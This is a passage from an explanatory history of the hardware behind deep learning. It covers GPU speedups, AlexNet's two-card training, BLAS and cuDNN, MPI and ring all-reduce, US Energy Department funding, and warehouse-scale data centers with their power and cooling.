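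| Weights in the layer | CPU time for 1 million examples | GPU time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The timings suggest that the larger gains came more from the CPU slowing down than from the GPU speeding up. Between the second and third rows, the CPU's time per weight more than tripled, while the GPU's fell by only about 15 percent. Raina and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the GPU, which can hide memory delays better when it has more blocks to switch between. The speedup was only about 10-fold for a network whose units each took input from a small patch of the image, and 5- to 15-fold for a different learning method called sparse coding. Even so, a four-layer network with about 100 million weights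 took around a day to train instead of several weeks.

Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported an even larger speedup, of 95 to 115 times. They trained convolutional networks on NORB, a set of photographs of toys. On one of their largest networks, a GTX 285 took 34 milliseconds per training image and an Intel Core i7 940 took 3,752. The CPU code used only one of the chip's four cores. If all four had worked at full efficiency, the GTX 285 would have been about 27 times faster.

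The 1 gigabyte of memory on Scherer and Behnke's card shaped their design. During training, the card has to keep every layer's outputs until the backward pass has used them. A large image could take up to 10 megabytes, so the card held only a few dozen images at a time. They merged two kinds of layer into one, which cut the memory needed for each set of outputs to a quarter of what it had been.

The Swiss laboratory IDSIA used the extra speed to test whether plain backpropagation failed on deep networks or only needed more training time. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained networks on MNIST digits that the program slightly distorted before every pass, so that a network rarely saw the same image twice. Their best network had 12.1 million weights in six layers and took 114.5 hours to train on a GTX 280. The card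 ran the training passes 40 times as fast as the computer's Core2 Quad 9450 processor, which would have needed about six months for the same run.

The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, while the best earlier methods, which were more complicated, misread 39 and 40. Luck alone could change such a count by about six, so the result is stronger evidence that a plain deep network could match the specialized methods than that it could beat them. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress may matter more than advances in algorithms and software, although their result also depended on the distorted images, a software technique. Their card made up to 5 billion weight updates per second, more than 60 times as many as SPERT-II.

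The IDSIA group then moved on to convolutional networks. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported the lowest published error rates, 2.53 percent on NORB and 19.51 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs.

The early studies measured different things, so their speedups don't form a single trend.

| Study | Task | Card | Compared with | Speedup |
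|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung | Running a text detector | Radeon 9700 Pro | Unnamed CPU | About 20 |
| Steinkraus and colleagues | Training on digits, 1,000 middle units | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 3 GHz Pentium 4, ordinary code | 3.3 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | Character recognition | GPU with pixel shaders | CPU, ordinary code | 3.1 to 4.1 |
| Raina and colleagues | Training deep belief networks | GTX 280 | Dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU, optimized library | 12.9 to 72.6 |
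| Scherer and Behnke | Training convolutional networks | GTX 285 | One core of a Core i7 940 | 95 to 115 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | Training on digits | GTX 280 | Core2 Quad 9450 | 40 |

Later critics argued that many such comparisons flattered the GPU.

### AlexNet

MNIST and NORB are small, simple datasets. ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million labeled web images, was a much harder test. Its yearly contest used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

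Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train a convolutional network on ImageNet, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code for CIFAR-10. He extended it to several GPUs and ran it on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, was the principal investigator.

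The network, later named AlexNet, had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that its size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it. Their cards were 3-gigabyte versions of the GTX 580, a gaming model that Nvidia had launched in 2010 at $499.

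The weights take up about 240 megabytes at 32 bits each. Training also needs two more numbers for every weight, the current correction and a running average of past corrections. The card must also store the outputs of all 650,000 neurons for each of the 128 images in a batch. Together these take about a gigabyte before any working space, and the largest networks the researchers could usefully train did not fit on one card.

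They therefore put half of the filters on each card. Exchanging results after every layer would have taken too long, so the cards communicated only at certain layers. For example, filters in the third layer took input from both cards, while filters in the fourth took input only from their own card. The split network trained slightly faster than a single-card version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, and its top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower.

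Training took about 90 passes through the images and lasted five to six days on the two cards. The rule of 6 FLOP per weight per example underestimates the arithmetic here, because a convolutional network reuses its weights within each image. Counting every position of every filter gives about 4.3 billion FLOP per image, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷ for the whole run. The two cards averaged roughly 1 trillion FLOP per second, about a third of their combined peak. An H100 running at full speed could do the same arithmetic in about eight minutes.

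Krizhevsky kept adjusting and retraining the network for a year. A full training run took five to six days, so one computer could complete about 65 runs in that time.

The results of the 2012 contest were:

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven networks, two of them first trained on all 15 million images | 15.3% |
| Runner-up, using hand-designed image features | 26.2% |

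The official winning margin of almost 11 points was the gap between the average of seven networks and the runner-up. A single network, trained in one run of five to six days, would still have won by 8 points.

The result depended on the network's design and training as well as on GPUs. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked a simpler neuron formula as the most important new feature of the design, ahead of the use of two GPUs. This formula, the rectified linear unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a test on CIFAR-10, a network with these units reached the same training error six times as fast as one with an older formula. To keep the network from memorizing its training images, the researchers showed it random crops and mirror images, which the CPU prepared while the GPUs were training. They also switched off half of the neurons at random in two of the layers,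 a method called dropout that roughly doubled the training needed.

According to the University of Toronto's own account, *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*, very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterward. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve their results, and they published their GPU code so that anyone with a suitable gaming card could use it.

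## What AI took over from scientific supercomputing

AlexNet ran on two gaming cards in one computer, and the memory on those cards limited its size. A larger network needed more cards and, beyond four or eight, more than one computer. Scientists who simulated weather, aircraft and nuclear weapons had been splitting calculations among many processors since the 1980s. Deep-learning researchers adopted these scientists' matrix libraries, fast networks and standard for sending messages between processors. Public science budgets had paid for much of this technology, and also for GPU features that neural networks hardly used.

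### Matrix libraries

A numerical library is a collection of tested routines that other programs can call. *A proposal for standard linear algebra subprograms* (Hanson, Krogh and Lawson, 1973), written under a NASA contract, suggested a common set for Fortran, the main scientific programming language. A volunteer committee spent the next four years developing the idea into the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, or BLAS. *Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms for FORTRAN Usage* (Lawson, Hanson and colleagues, 1977) describes 38 routines for short, common jobs, such as multiplying two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the products.

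Scientific programs often spend much of their running time in a few linear algebra operations. The Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms (BLAS) standardized the names and inputs of routines for these operations and came with hand-tuned versions for IBM, Control Data and Univac computers. A program that called BLAS could move from one of these machines to another and stay fast.

The journal version of BLAS appeared in 1979. Papers added matrix-vector operations in 1988 and products of two matrices in 1990, according to Netlib's *BLAS Papers*. LAPACK, a 1990s library for solving systems of equations and related problems, does most of its computation through matrix products. *The Evolution of Mathematical Software* (Dongarra, 2022) explains that LAPACK does this because the processor waits less for memory when it works on large matrix products. Only BLAS, the layer beneath LAPACK, has to change for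 a new machine.

Nvidia wrote a GPU version of BLAS, cuBLAS, to go with CUDA. Dongarra's group at the University of Tennessee then built MAGMA, which brought LAPACK's methods to GPUs. It now has about 750 routines, according to *MAGMA*, a 2024 paper on the library. The paper lists the US Department of Energy as its sponsor.

Deep-learning programs could call BLAS directly for fully connected layers, but BLAS has no routine for the sliding filters of a convolutional network. The usual solution copies every window of the image into its own column of a large matrix and multiplies that matrix by the filters. *Low-memory GEMM-based convolution algorithms for deep neural networks* (2017) credits this method to Yangqing Jia, who wrote the deep-learning program Caffe, but Chellapilla, Puri and Simard had already used it in 2006. *Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks for Pixelwise Classification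 on Heterogeneous Hardware Systems* (2015) explains that Caffe passed the multiplication to cuBLAS, clBLAS or OpenBLAS, depending on the hardware. By 2020 all the major deep-learning frameworks used the method, according to *High Performance and Portable Convolution Operators for ARM-based Multicore Processors* (2020).

Copying every window of the images into one matrix uses a lot of memory. In *cuDNN*, Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) tested a layer that applies 11 × 11 filters to 128 color images of 128 × 128 pixels. The images take up 25 megabytes. Each filter fits in 118 × 118 positions, and each window contains 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 numbers, so the full matrix would have 128 × 118 × 118 × 363 = 647 million numbers. At 32 bits each, that is 2.6 gigabytes, almost all the memory on one of AlexNet's cards. Nvidia's cuDNN library instead builds small pieces of the matrix in the GPU's on-chip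 memory just before multiplying them.

Chetlur and colleagues modeled cuDNN's purpose on that of BLAS, so that researchers would not have to rewrite their code for every new chip. Adding cuDNN to Caffe made a standard network 36 percent faster. Without retuning, the library reached 23 to 35 percent of peak speed on a Tesla K40 and 30 to 51 percent on a newer gaming card, the GTX 980.

Krizhevsky wrote his own convolution code for the 2012 breakthrough rather than relying on these libraries. A later version of his code was sometimes faster than cuDNN, which ran at between 0.8 and 2.25 times its speed. The libraries mattered more to later researchers, who could use them to train standard convolutional networks without writing any parallel code. AMD's *Installing MAGMA for ROCm* (2024) explains how to use MAGMA's equation solvers with PyTorch, a popular deep-learning framework, but ordinary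 training rarely requires solving systems of equations.

### Message passing and fast networks

In a large supercomputer, each processor has its own memory and can get data from other processors only through messages. Computer makers once each supplied their own incompatible software for this. In 1994 a group of companies, laboratories and universities published a common standard, the Message Passing Interface (MPI). MPI runs many copies of a program, numbers them and lets them send blocks of data to one another.

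MPI also has operations that involve every copy. In an *all-reduce*, each copy contributes a list of numbers and all of them receive the sum. A simulation might use it to check the total error over all its regions after each step. Rabenseifner reported that all-reduce accounted for 37 percent of the time spent in MPI across all users of a Cray T3E supercomputer in Stuttgart. Supercomputing centers therefore had good reason to speed it up. *Optimization of Collective Communication Operations in MPICH*, by Thakur, Rabenseifner and Gropp, describes how a free version of MPI came to choose among several algorithms according to message size.

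Messages also need a fast network. Several large computer makers published the InfiniBand standard in 2000 as a general way to connect servers and storage, but supercomputers became one of its main markets. InfiniBand had much higher bandwidth than most office Ethernet and delivered small messages in microseconds. It also allowed remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor.

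### Eleven billion weights on 16 servers

Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, combined supercomputing equipment with gaming cards. (COTS stands for commercial off-the-shelf, and HPC for high-performance computing.) Google had just trained a network with more than a billion weights on 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines, which few other researchers could afford. The Stanford and Nvidia group used 16 servers, each with two quad-core CPUs, four GTX 680 gaming cards with 4 gigabytes of memory apiece, and a 56-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand adapter.

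The simplest way to use many GPUs is *data parallelism*. Every GPU keeps a full copy of the network and works on different training examples, and the GPUs then average their gradients, the lists of corrections to the weights. Coates and colleagues calculated what that would cost for a network with 250 million weights, about as many as they could fit on one GPU. At 4 bytes per weight, the gradients take up 1 gigabyte, or 8 gigabits:

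- over ordinary Ethernet at 1 gigabit per second, 8 ÷ 1 = 8 seconds
- over InfiniBand at 56 gigabits per second, 8 ÷ 56 = 0.14 seconds

The GPU needed only milliseconds per image to calculate the gradients. At 5 milliseconds per image, for example, it would finish a batch of 100 in half a second and then wait 8 seconds for the Ethernet transfer.

Data parallelism also could not handle a network too big for one card. At 4 bytes each, 11.2 billion weights take up 45 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of a GTX 680. Coates and colleagues therefore used *model parallelism*, in which each GPU holds a different part of the network and all of them work on the same images. With four GPUs, each would take one quarter of a 200 × 200 image. Each neuron in the first layer took input from a window of 20 × 20 pixels, so a GPU needed data from its neighbors only for neurons near the edges of its quarter.

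The group used MPI for all messages between GPUs. They chose MVAPICH2, a free version from Ohio State University that could send data from one GPU's memory to a GPU in another server. They still found message passing awkward for neural networks, so they wrote a layer of software that worked out which values each GPU lacked and fetched them.

The group's first program for the matrix arithmetic ran at 300 billion operations per second on GPUs capable of more than 1 trillion. Each neuron had its own small window on the input and its own weights, so the full weight matrix was mostly zeros and poorly suited to fast routines for full matrices. The group changed the network so that blocks of neurons shared a window, which made each block's weights a small, full matrix, and adapted MAGMA's multiplication code to these blocks. The main operations then ran at 700 to 885 billion operations per second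 on a GTX 680.

Three servers, with 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs in total, could train a network with 1 billion weights in a couple of days. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* instead gives the hardware as two CPU cores and four GPUs. All 16 servers could train a network with 11.2 billion weights in about three days. That was 6.5 times as many weights as Google's largest network had, and it took fewer than 2 percent as many machines. Small networks gained little from extra GPUs, because communication took up too much of the time.

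But the larger network wasn't better. Coates and colleagues trained both networks on 10 million unlabeled YouTube thumbnails, then looked for single neurons that responded to particular objects. The table gives the accuracy of the best neuron for each.

| Object | Guessing | 1.8 billion weights | 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
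| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Researchers suggested in 2013 that networks of this size might need new algorithms. At least for this kind of learning, they could build larger networks than they knew how to use.

### The ring all-reduce

Data parallelism became the more common method for neural networks that fit on one GPU or in one server, and its speed depends on how the GPUs combine their gradients. In the obvious method, one GPU collects the gradients from all the others, averages them and sends the result back. The research arm of the Chinese search company Baidu worked through an example with 300 million weights, or 1.2 gigabytes of gradients, and a network that carries 1 gigabyte per second. Collecting the gradients takes 1.2 seconds with two GPUs and 10.8 seconds with ten, because the collecting GPU receives nine sets instead of one. Sending the average back takes as long again.

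A *ring all-reduce* spreads this work evenly. Suppose GPUs A, B and C each hold a list of gradients and cut it into three chunks.

1. A sends its chunk 1 to B, B sends its chunk 2 to C, and C sends its chunk 3 to A. Each GPU adds the chunk it receives to its own copy.
2. Each GPU passes on the sum it has just made. C now holds the complete sum for chunk 1, A for chunk 2 and B for chunk 3.
3. Each GPU passes its complete chunk to the next GPU, which stores it in place of its own partial version.
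4. Each GPU passes on the chunk it has just received, and all three now have the full result.

With *N* GPUs, the adding takes *N* − 1 rounds and the copying another *N* − 1. If the gradients contain *K* bytes, each GPU sends *K*/*N* bytes per round, so it sends a total of

2 × (*N* − 1) × *K*/*N* = 2*K* × (1 − 1/*N*)

This total never reaches 2*K*, however many GPUs join the ring. In Baidu's example:

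| GPUs | Collecting at one GPU | Complete ring all-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 10 | 10.8 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 40 | 46.8 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

No method can send less data than the ring. Patarasuk and Yuan, in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* (2009), proved that adding up one number from each of *N* machines, and giving every machine the sum, takes at least 2 × (*N* − 1) messages. Their proof adds one machine at a time and shows that each addition requires at least two more messages, intuitively because the new machine must send its number and receive the sum. If each machine holds *K* bytes, the machines together must send at least 2 × (*N* − 1) × *K* bytes, and the ring divides that total equally among them. They built their algorithm from three existing ideas and presented the combination and the proof as their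 contribution.

The ring's weakness is its number of rounds. With 1,024 machines it takes 2,046 rounds, while the older "butterfly" method, in which machines exchange data in pairs, takes 20. If starting a message takes 10 microseconds, startup takes about 20 milliseconds in total for the ring and 0.2 for the butterfly. That hardly matters for a gigabyte of gradients but would dominate the time for a few kilobytes. The butterfly sends just as little data, but on many clusters its messages can compete for the same links, which the ring avoids. *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms* (2024) describes a method that sends the minimum amount of data in few rounds and works for any number of processors.

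Supercomputing methods reached deep learning partly through individual researchers. Andrew Ng, Adam Coates and Bryan Catanzaro, who co-wrote the 16-server paper, went on to Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, where, according to The Next Platform, they borrowed methods from supercomputing. In early 2017 the laboratory published its ring all-reduce library and described the technique as common in supercomputing but little used in deep learning. Programmers could embed the library in any program that used MPI.

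Baidu tested a language model with 300 million weights on 40 GPUs in five servers, joined by InfiniBand at about 6 gigabytes per second. Each GPU sends and receives about 2.4 gigabytes in the all-reduce, which should take 400 milliseconds. A training step took 370 milliseconds on one GPU and 650 to 700 on 40. The 40-GPU step was shorter than the 770 milliseconds of calculation and communication combined because the program started sending the output layer's gradients while it was still calculating the others. insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017) reported a 31-fold speedup on 40 GPUs. The language model's step times imply a speedup of only 21 to 23, since 40 GPUs processed 40 times as many examples in 1.8 to 1.9 times as long.

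Uber's engineers turned Baidu's code into Horovod, a free add-on for Google's TensorFlow framework. Sergeev and Del Balso (2018) explain in *Horovod* that TensorFlow's usual method relied on parameter servers, processes that collect gradients from the GPUs and send back updated weights. With 128 GPUs, Uber lost about half of its computing power to communication. Horovod raised efficiency to 88 percent on two image networks, and users had to change only a few lines of their programs. Horovod still used MPI to launch the copies of a program, but it ran the all-reduce with NCCL, Nvidia's communication library.

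Horovod's tests also show when deep learning needed a supercomputer's network. Uber trained two image models at 88 percent efficiency over 25-gigabit Ethernet, and RDMA made them only 3 to 4 percent faster. It made a third model, VGG-16, 30 percent faster because VGG-16 has many more weights to exchange. AI needed high bandwidth, which InfiniBand offered early, but by 2017 Ethernet had become fast enough for some models.

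### What public science budgets paid for

Scientific buyers also influenced the design of GPUs. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, and a 64-bit or double-precision number about sixteen. In 32 bits, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again, and such errors can ruin the result of a simulation that takes millions of small steps. Supercomputer rankings also use a 64-bit test, the Linpack benchmark. Dongarra (2021) traces it to an appendix in the 1979 LINPACK user guide, meant to help users estimate how long their own problems would take.

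Nvidia first offered 64-bit arithmetic in 2008, at about one-twelfth of the 32-bit speed. Its Tesla C2050 card, released in 2010, ran 64-bit work at half the 32-bit speed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory bought 18,688 Tesla cards with fast 64-bit arithmetic for Titan, a supercomputer it completed in 2012.

Neural networks did not need 64-bit arithmetic. AlexNet used 32-bit numbers, and the GTX 680 cards in the 16-server cluster did 64-bit arithmetic at only one twenty-fourth of their 32-bit speed. Later AI chips went down to 16 bits and fewer, and some recent ones have cut back their 64-bit hardware.

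The Tesla C2050 also introduced error correction to Nvidia's GPUs. Electrical disturbances and cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in memory. Error-correcting memory typically stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. If a GPU without it had one harmful flip every ten years, a computer with two cards would have one every five years, and Titan, with 18,688 cards, would have one about every five hours.

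Deep learning began on hardware without error correction, including the GTX cards used for AlexNet and in the Stanford cluster. Later training steps correct many small errors in the weights, but a flip in the wrong bit can turn a weight into an enormous number and ruin the run. AI companies came to need error correction once they trained on thousands of GPUs for weeks at a time, and by then it was a standard feature of data-center cards.

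The US Department of Energy wanted an exascale computer, one that performs 10¹⁸ 64-bit operations per second, and it paid chip companies for research as well as for machines. Nvidia received about $12 million from the department's FastForward program in 2012. Through PathForward, which began in 2017, the department split $258 million among six companies, including Nvidia, over three years, and the companies had to pay at least 40 percent of the total cost. These sums were small for Nvidia. An equal share of PathForward would have been $43 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $7 billion it spent on research and development in the three fiscal years ending in January 2020.

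Orders for whole machines were larger. In November 2014 the department announced $325 million for two supercomputers, Summit at Oak Ridge and Sierra at Lawrence Livermore, with IBM processors and Nvidia GPUs. Both relied on NVLink, a direct connection between chips that Nvidia had announced that March. Summit opened in 2018 with 27,648 GPUs, six to a server in two groups of three. Through NVLink, each GPU could send 50 gigabytes per second to each of the other two in its group, about three times what a standard expansion slot carried. InfiniBand networking from Mellanox linked the servers. Nvidia bought Mellanox in 2020 for about $7 billion.

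AI needed fast links between GPUs, but it's less clear that the laboratories' order was necessary to get them. In 2016, two years before Summit opened, Nvidia was selling NVLink in the DGX-1, a deep learning server. The order did reduce Nvidia's risk in developing the technology, because it promised a large sale when few companies were buying AI servers.

By then, science was also benefiting from AI. GPUs designed for deep learning could do 16-bit arithmetic much faster than 64-bit, and the Energy Department's Exascale Computing Project paid for methods that would let scientists use the faster arithmetic. A program first solves a system of equations roughly in low precision. It then measures the remaining error in 64 bits, solves for a correction and repeats until the answer is accurate enough. Farber's *ECP releases of the tested and verified MAGMA Numerical Linear Algebra Library* reports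 that MAGMA made a simulation of a fusion reactor 3.5 times as fast by using Nvidia's low-precision matrix units.

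## What AI took over from the web companies' data centers

Google trained its billion-weight network on 16,000 CPU cores in the same kind of ordinary machines that ran its search and mail. By then, web companies had spent more than a decade learning to run thousands of cheap computers as one system. AI developers took over those methods, along with buildings, electricity supplies and large amounts of data. They have since had to replace much of the equipment inside the buildings.

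### One computer the size of a warehouse

In July 1999, Google's co-founder Larry Page ordered racks of servers made mostly from desktop-PC parts (AIwire, 2014). The racks cost $109,200 each and just under $2.3 million in total, which implies that he ordered 21. The order used almost a tenth of the company's venture funding.

Desktop parts fail more often than the parts in expensive servers. Google made up for this in software, as Barroso, Dean and Hölzle (2003) explain in *Web Search for a Planet*. Google split its web index into pieces and kept each piece on several machines, so that when one PC failed, another could answer in its place. By 2003, the company had clusters of more than 15,000 PCs.

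Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan (2018), in *The Datacenter as a Computer*, call a data center of the kind web companies built a warehouse-scale computer. An older data center houses many small applications on separate equipment, often for different companies. A warehouse-scale computer belongs to one organization, which runs a few very large services on nearly uniform machines. The book reports between 1.2 and 16 restarts per server per year, depending on the site. At those rates, a cluster of 10,000 servers has about 33 to 440 restarts a day. A service with a target of 99.99 percent availability can be down for only about an hour a year, so its software has to handle failures routinely.

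The network was a compromise between bandwidth and cost, because a switch with 10 times the capacity often cost about 100 times as much. In one of the book's examples, 40 servers connect to a switch in their rack at 40 gigabits per second each, but the rack's links to the rest of the building carry only 10 gigabits per second per server. Web companies gradually moved toward flat networks, in which many cheap switches together give any server about the same bandwidth to any other. Google reported in 2015 that its newest network let 100,000 servers exchange data at 10 gigabits per second each.

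The companies also reduced the electricity used for cooling and lost in power delivery. A conventional backup supply converts alternating current to direct current for its batteries and then back again, which can waste 15 percent of the power. Google put batteries next to the servers, where they need only a small current to stay charged. In a Google data center with servers from late 2017, cooling took 3 percent of peak power and losses in power delivery took 7 percent. The companies also signed long-term contracts for electricity. In 2010, for example, Google agreed to buy the output of a 114-megawatt wind farm in Iowa for 20 years.

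### Renting out the machines

Start-ups and computer makers had been selling remote computing on demand for years before Amazon Web Services opened in March 2006, according to The Next Platform. Amazon's advantage was that it already knew how to run large numbers of servers cheaply. Werner Vogels, its chief technology officer, has called it a myth that Amazon began renting out computers to make money from capacity that stood idle outside the Christmas shopping season, though the story is popular. He said customers would have used up the spare machines within two months of the launch.

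Cloud computing works as a business because customers are busy at different times. Suppose three companies each need 100 servers at their busiest hour and 20 the rest of the day. Buying their own, they would need 300 in total. If their busy hours never coincide, a cloud company can serve all three with 140. Software makes this practical by dividing a physical server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, so strangers can share one server safely. From 2009, Amazon also sold idle capacity at a lower, changing price, which is closer to the popular story that its cloud business began by renting out spare servers.

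Amazon added GPUs to its cloud service in November 2010. AWS described a machine with eight CPU cores and two Nvidia Tesla M2050 cards. *Amazon Launches Supercomputing In The Cloud* (Babcock, 2010) gave the price as $2.10 an hour and the intended uses as graphics rendering and simulation.

The rented cards had as much memory as the ones that trained AlexNet two years later, and about two-thirds of their speed. One training run like AlexNet's would have taken eight or nine days and cost a little over $400. But renting the machine for the whole year that Krizhevsky spent on his network would have cost about $18,400, while two gaming cards cost around $1,000. Amazon also neglected this line of machines, and its next one for general GPU computing arrived only in 2016, according to TOP500 (2016). In between, it offered GPUs meant for graphics, which lacked error correction.

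### Sixteen thousand cores and ten million video frames

Google's researchers wanted to build neural networks too big to fit in a GPU's memory. Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) note in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* that GPUs of the time typically had less than 6 gigabytes. Their largest network had 1.7 billion weights, which take up 6.8 gigabytes. They wrote a system called DistBelief to spread such networks over ordinary servers.

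Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used DistBelief for a network with 1 billion weights. One copy of the network occupied 169 machines with 16 cores each. Five copies ran at once, each on a fifth of the training images, and 256 parameter servers held the current weights. Training went as follows:

1. Each copy fetched the latest weights from the parameter servers.
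2. It processed 100 images and calculated the gradients.
3. It sent the gradients back, and the servers changed the weights at once.
4. It started on the next 100 images without waiting for the other copies.

Because of the last step, copies often worked from old weights. Suppose two copies both fetch a weight of 5.0. The first sends a correction of −0.2, and the server now holds 4.8. The second then sends −0.3, which it calculated for a weight of 5.0, and the server applies it anyway and gets 4.5. Dean and colleagues admitted that there was little theory to show this was safe, but they found that it worked very well. It helped to give each weight its own step size,

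step size = γ ÷ √(sum of the squares of that weight's past gradients)

where γ is a constant. A weight with past gradients of 3 and 4 gets a step of γ ÷ 5, so weights that have been changing a lot move more cautiously.

In return, the copies did not have to wait for one another. At the restart rates above, 1,000 machines would have between 10 and 130 restarts in three days. With DistBelief, a restart stopped only one copy, but it would have stopped the whole run if all the copies had to finish each step together.

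The run took three days on 1,000 machines and used 10 million unlabeled frames, each from a different YouTube video. Le and colleagues then looked for a neuron that responded to faces. The best one separated faces from other pictures with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for always answering "no face" and 74 percent for the best of 100,000 simple filters. When they retrained the network without the images in which a face detector had found a face, accuracy fell to 72.5 percent, so the network had learned about faces from the videos. After further training with labels, it classified 15.8 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly among 22,000 categories, a relative improvement of 70 percent on the previous best.

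Adding machines brought diminishing returns. Dean and colleagues ran the 1.7-billion-weight network 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, so each machine did about 15 percent of what it could do alone. A speech network with 42 million weights ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one. Running many copies of the network worked better. With 200 copies, the speech network reached the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a GPU needed, though the researchers set no limit on the number of machines.

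Google had shown that a company could train very large neural networks without special chips, but at a price that suited almost no one else. Renting 16,000 cores for three days on Amazon's GPU machines would have cost about $300,000, and the machines would have come with 4,000 GPUs. Coates and colleagues needed only 12 gaming cards for a network of similar size. By 2017, according to the computer-science blog muratbuffalo, newer systems had long surpassed DistBelief, which could not spread training over many GPUs. Google itself concluded that CPUs were too expensive for running neural networks for all its users, which led it to develop the TPU.

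### The parts that lasted

Dean and colleagues considered running their training on MapReduce, Google's system for processing large amounts of data, but rejected it because training repeats the same steps too many times. In the second of their two training methods, a coordinator gives out small pieces of work, so faster machines do more of them. Near the end of a batch, it gives the last pieces to several machines and uses whichever answer arrives first, a technique borrowed from MapReduce.

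AI developers also adopted scheduling software from the web companies' data centers. In a warehouse-scale computer, a scheduler decides which machine runs each task. Google's is called Borg, and Barroso and colleagues describe Kubernetes as a free program based on the same ideas. Users state how much computing and memory a task needs, and Kubernetes finds a suitable machine. OpenAI reported in 2021 that it trained models on Kubernetes clusters of up to 7,500 servers. The copies of each training program still communicated through MPI.

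The web companies' methods for tolerating failures worked less well for AI training. Developers later mostly went back to having all chips finish each step together, because out-of-date gradients can make a network learn worse. One broken chip can therefore stop thousands of others. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when it trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Developers save the weights to storage at intervals and restart from the last saved copy after a failure.

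Web companies had already built systems that spread files over thousands of disks, and these could hold the training data. The YouTube frames alone came to about 1.2 terabytes before compression, several hundred times the memory of a gaming card. The data was also a by-product of the web business. Google owned YouTube, and it trained the speech network for its commercial speech service on 1.1 billion examples.

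The web companies also provided sites and money for AI. Barroso and colleagues estimate that a data center costs $10 to $20 per watt, excluding the computers, or $1 billion to $2 billion for 100 megawatts. The building lasts more than a decade and the servers three or four years, so a company that already had a site and a power connection could install AI chips when it next replaced its servers. Profits from advertising, shopping and cloud rental then paid for new sites. In February 2026, Google announced capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, according to Latitude Media's *Inside Google's massive AI capex* (2026).

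### Racks, cooling and links

A traditional circuit to a rack carries at most about 6 kilowatts, according to Barroso and colleagues, but some racks in large data centers were drawing tens of kilowatts by 2018. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, says in *Energy and thermal efficiency* that AI racks now often exceed 50 to 100 kilowatts.

| Rack | Power |
|---|---|
| Traditional circuit | about 6 kW |
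| Average rack, all data centers, about 2022 | 8 kW |
| Average rack, all data centers, about 2024 | 17 kW |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | up to 120 kW |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra rack, as announced in 2025 for 2027 | 600 kW |

Companies pack the chips this tightly because copper cables can carry the fast signals between them only a couple of meters. A GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs, and each can send about 900 gigabytes per second to the others. A server in the web-era example could send 1.25 gigabytes per second out of its rack, about 1/700 as much. Web programmers could work around a slow network by keeping related tasks in one rack, but in training, every chip has to exchange gradients with all the others at each step.

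Ordinary air cooling cannot keep up with such racks. The volume of air a rack needs each second is

air flow = power ÷ (heat capacity of air × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms. If the air warms by 12 degrees as it passes through, a 6-kilowatt rack needs 0.4 cubic meters per second and a 120-kilowatt rack needs 8.3. To cool the 120-kilowatt rack through a front of 1.2 square meters, the air would have to move at about 25 kilometers per hour. For the same temperature rise, water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air, so 2.4 liters per second would cool that rack.

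The usual liquid cooling system runs coolant through metal cold plates mounted on the hottest chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer*. ASHRAE's *Emergence and Expansion of Liquid Cooling in Mainstream Data Centers* (2021) warned that liquid cooling was becoming a requirement in some cases. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, which the company links in groups of up to 9,216 chips, has forced a large shift to liquid cooling, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*.

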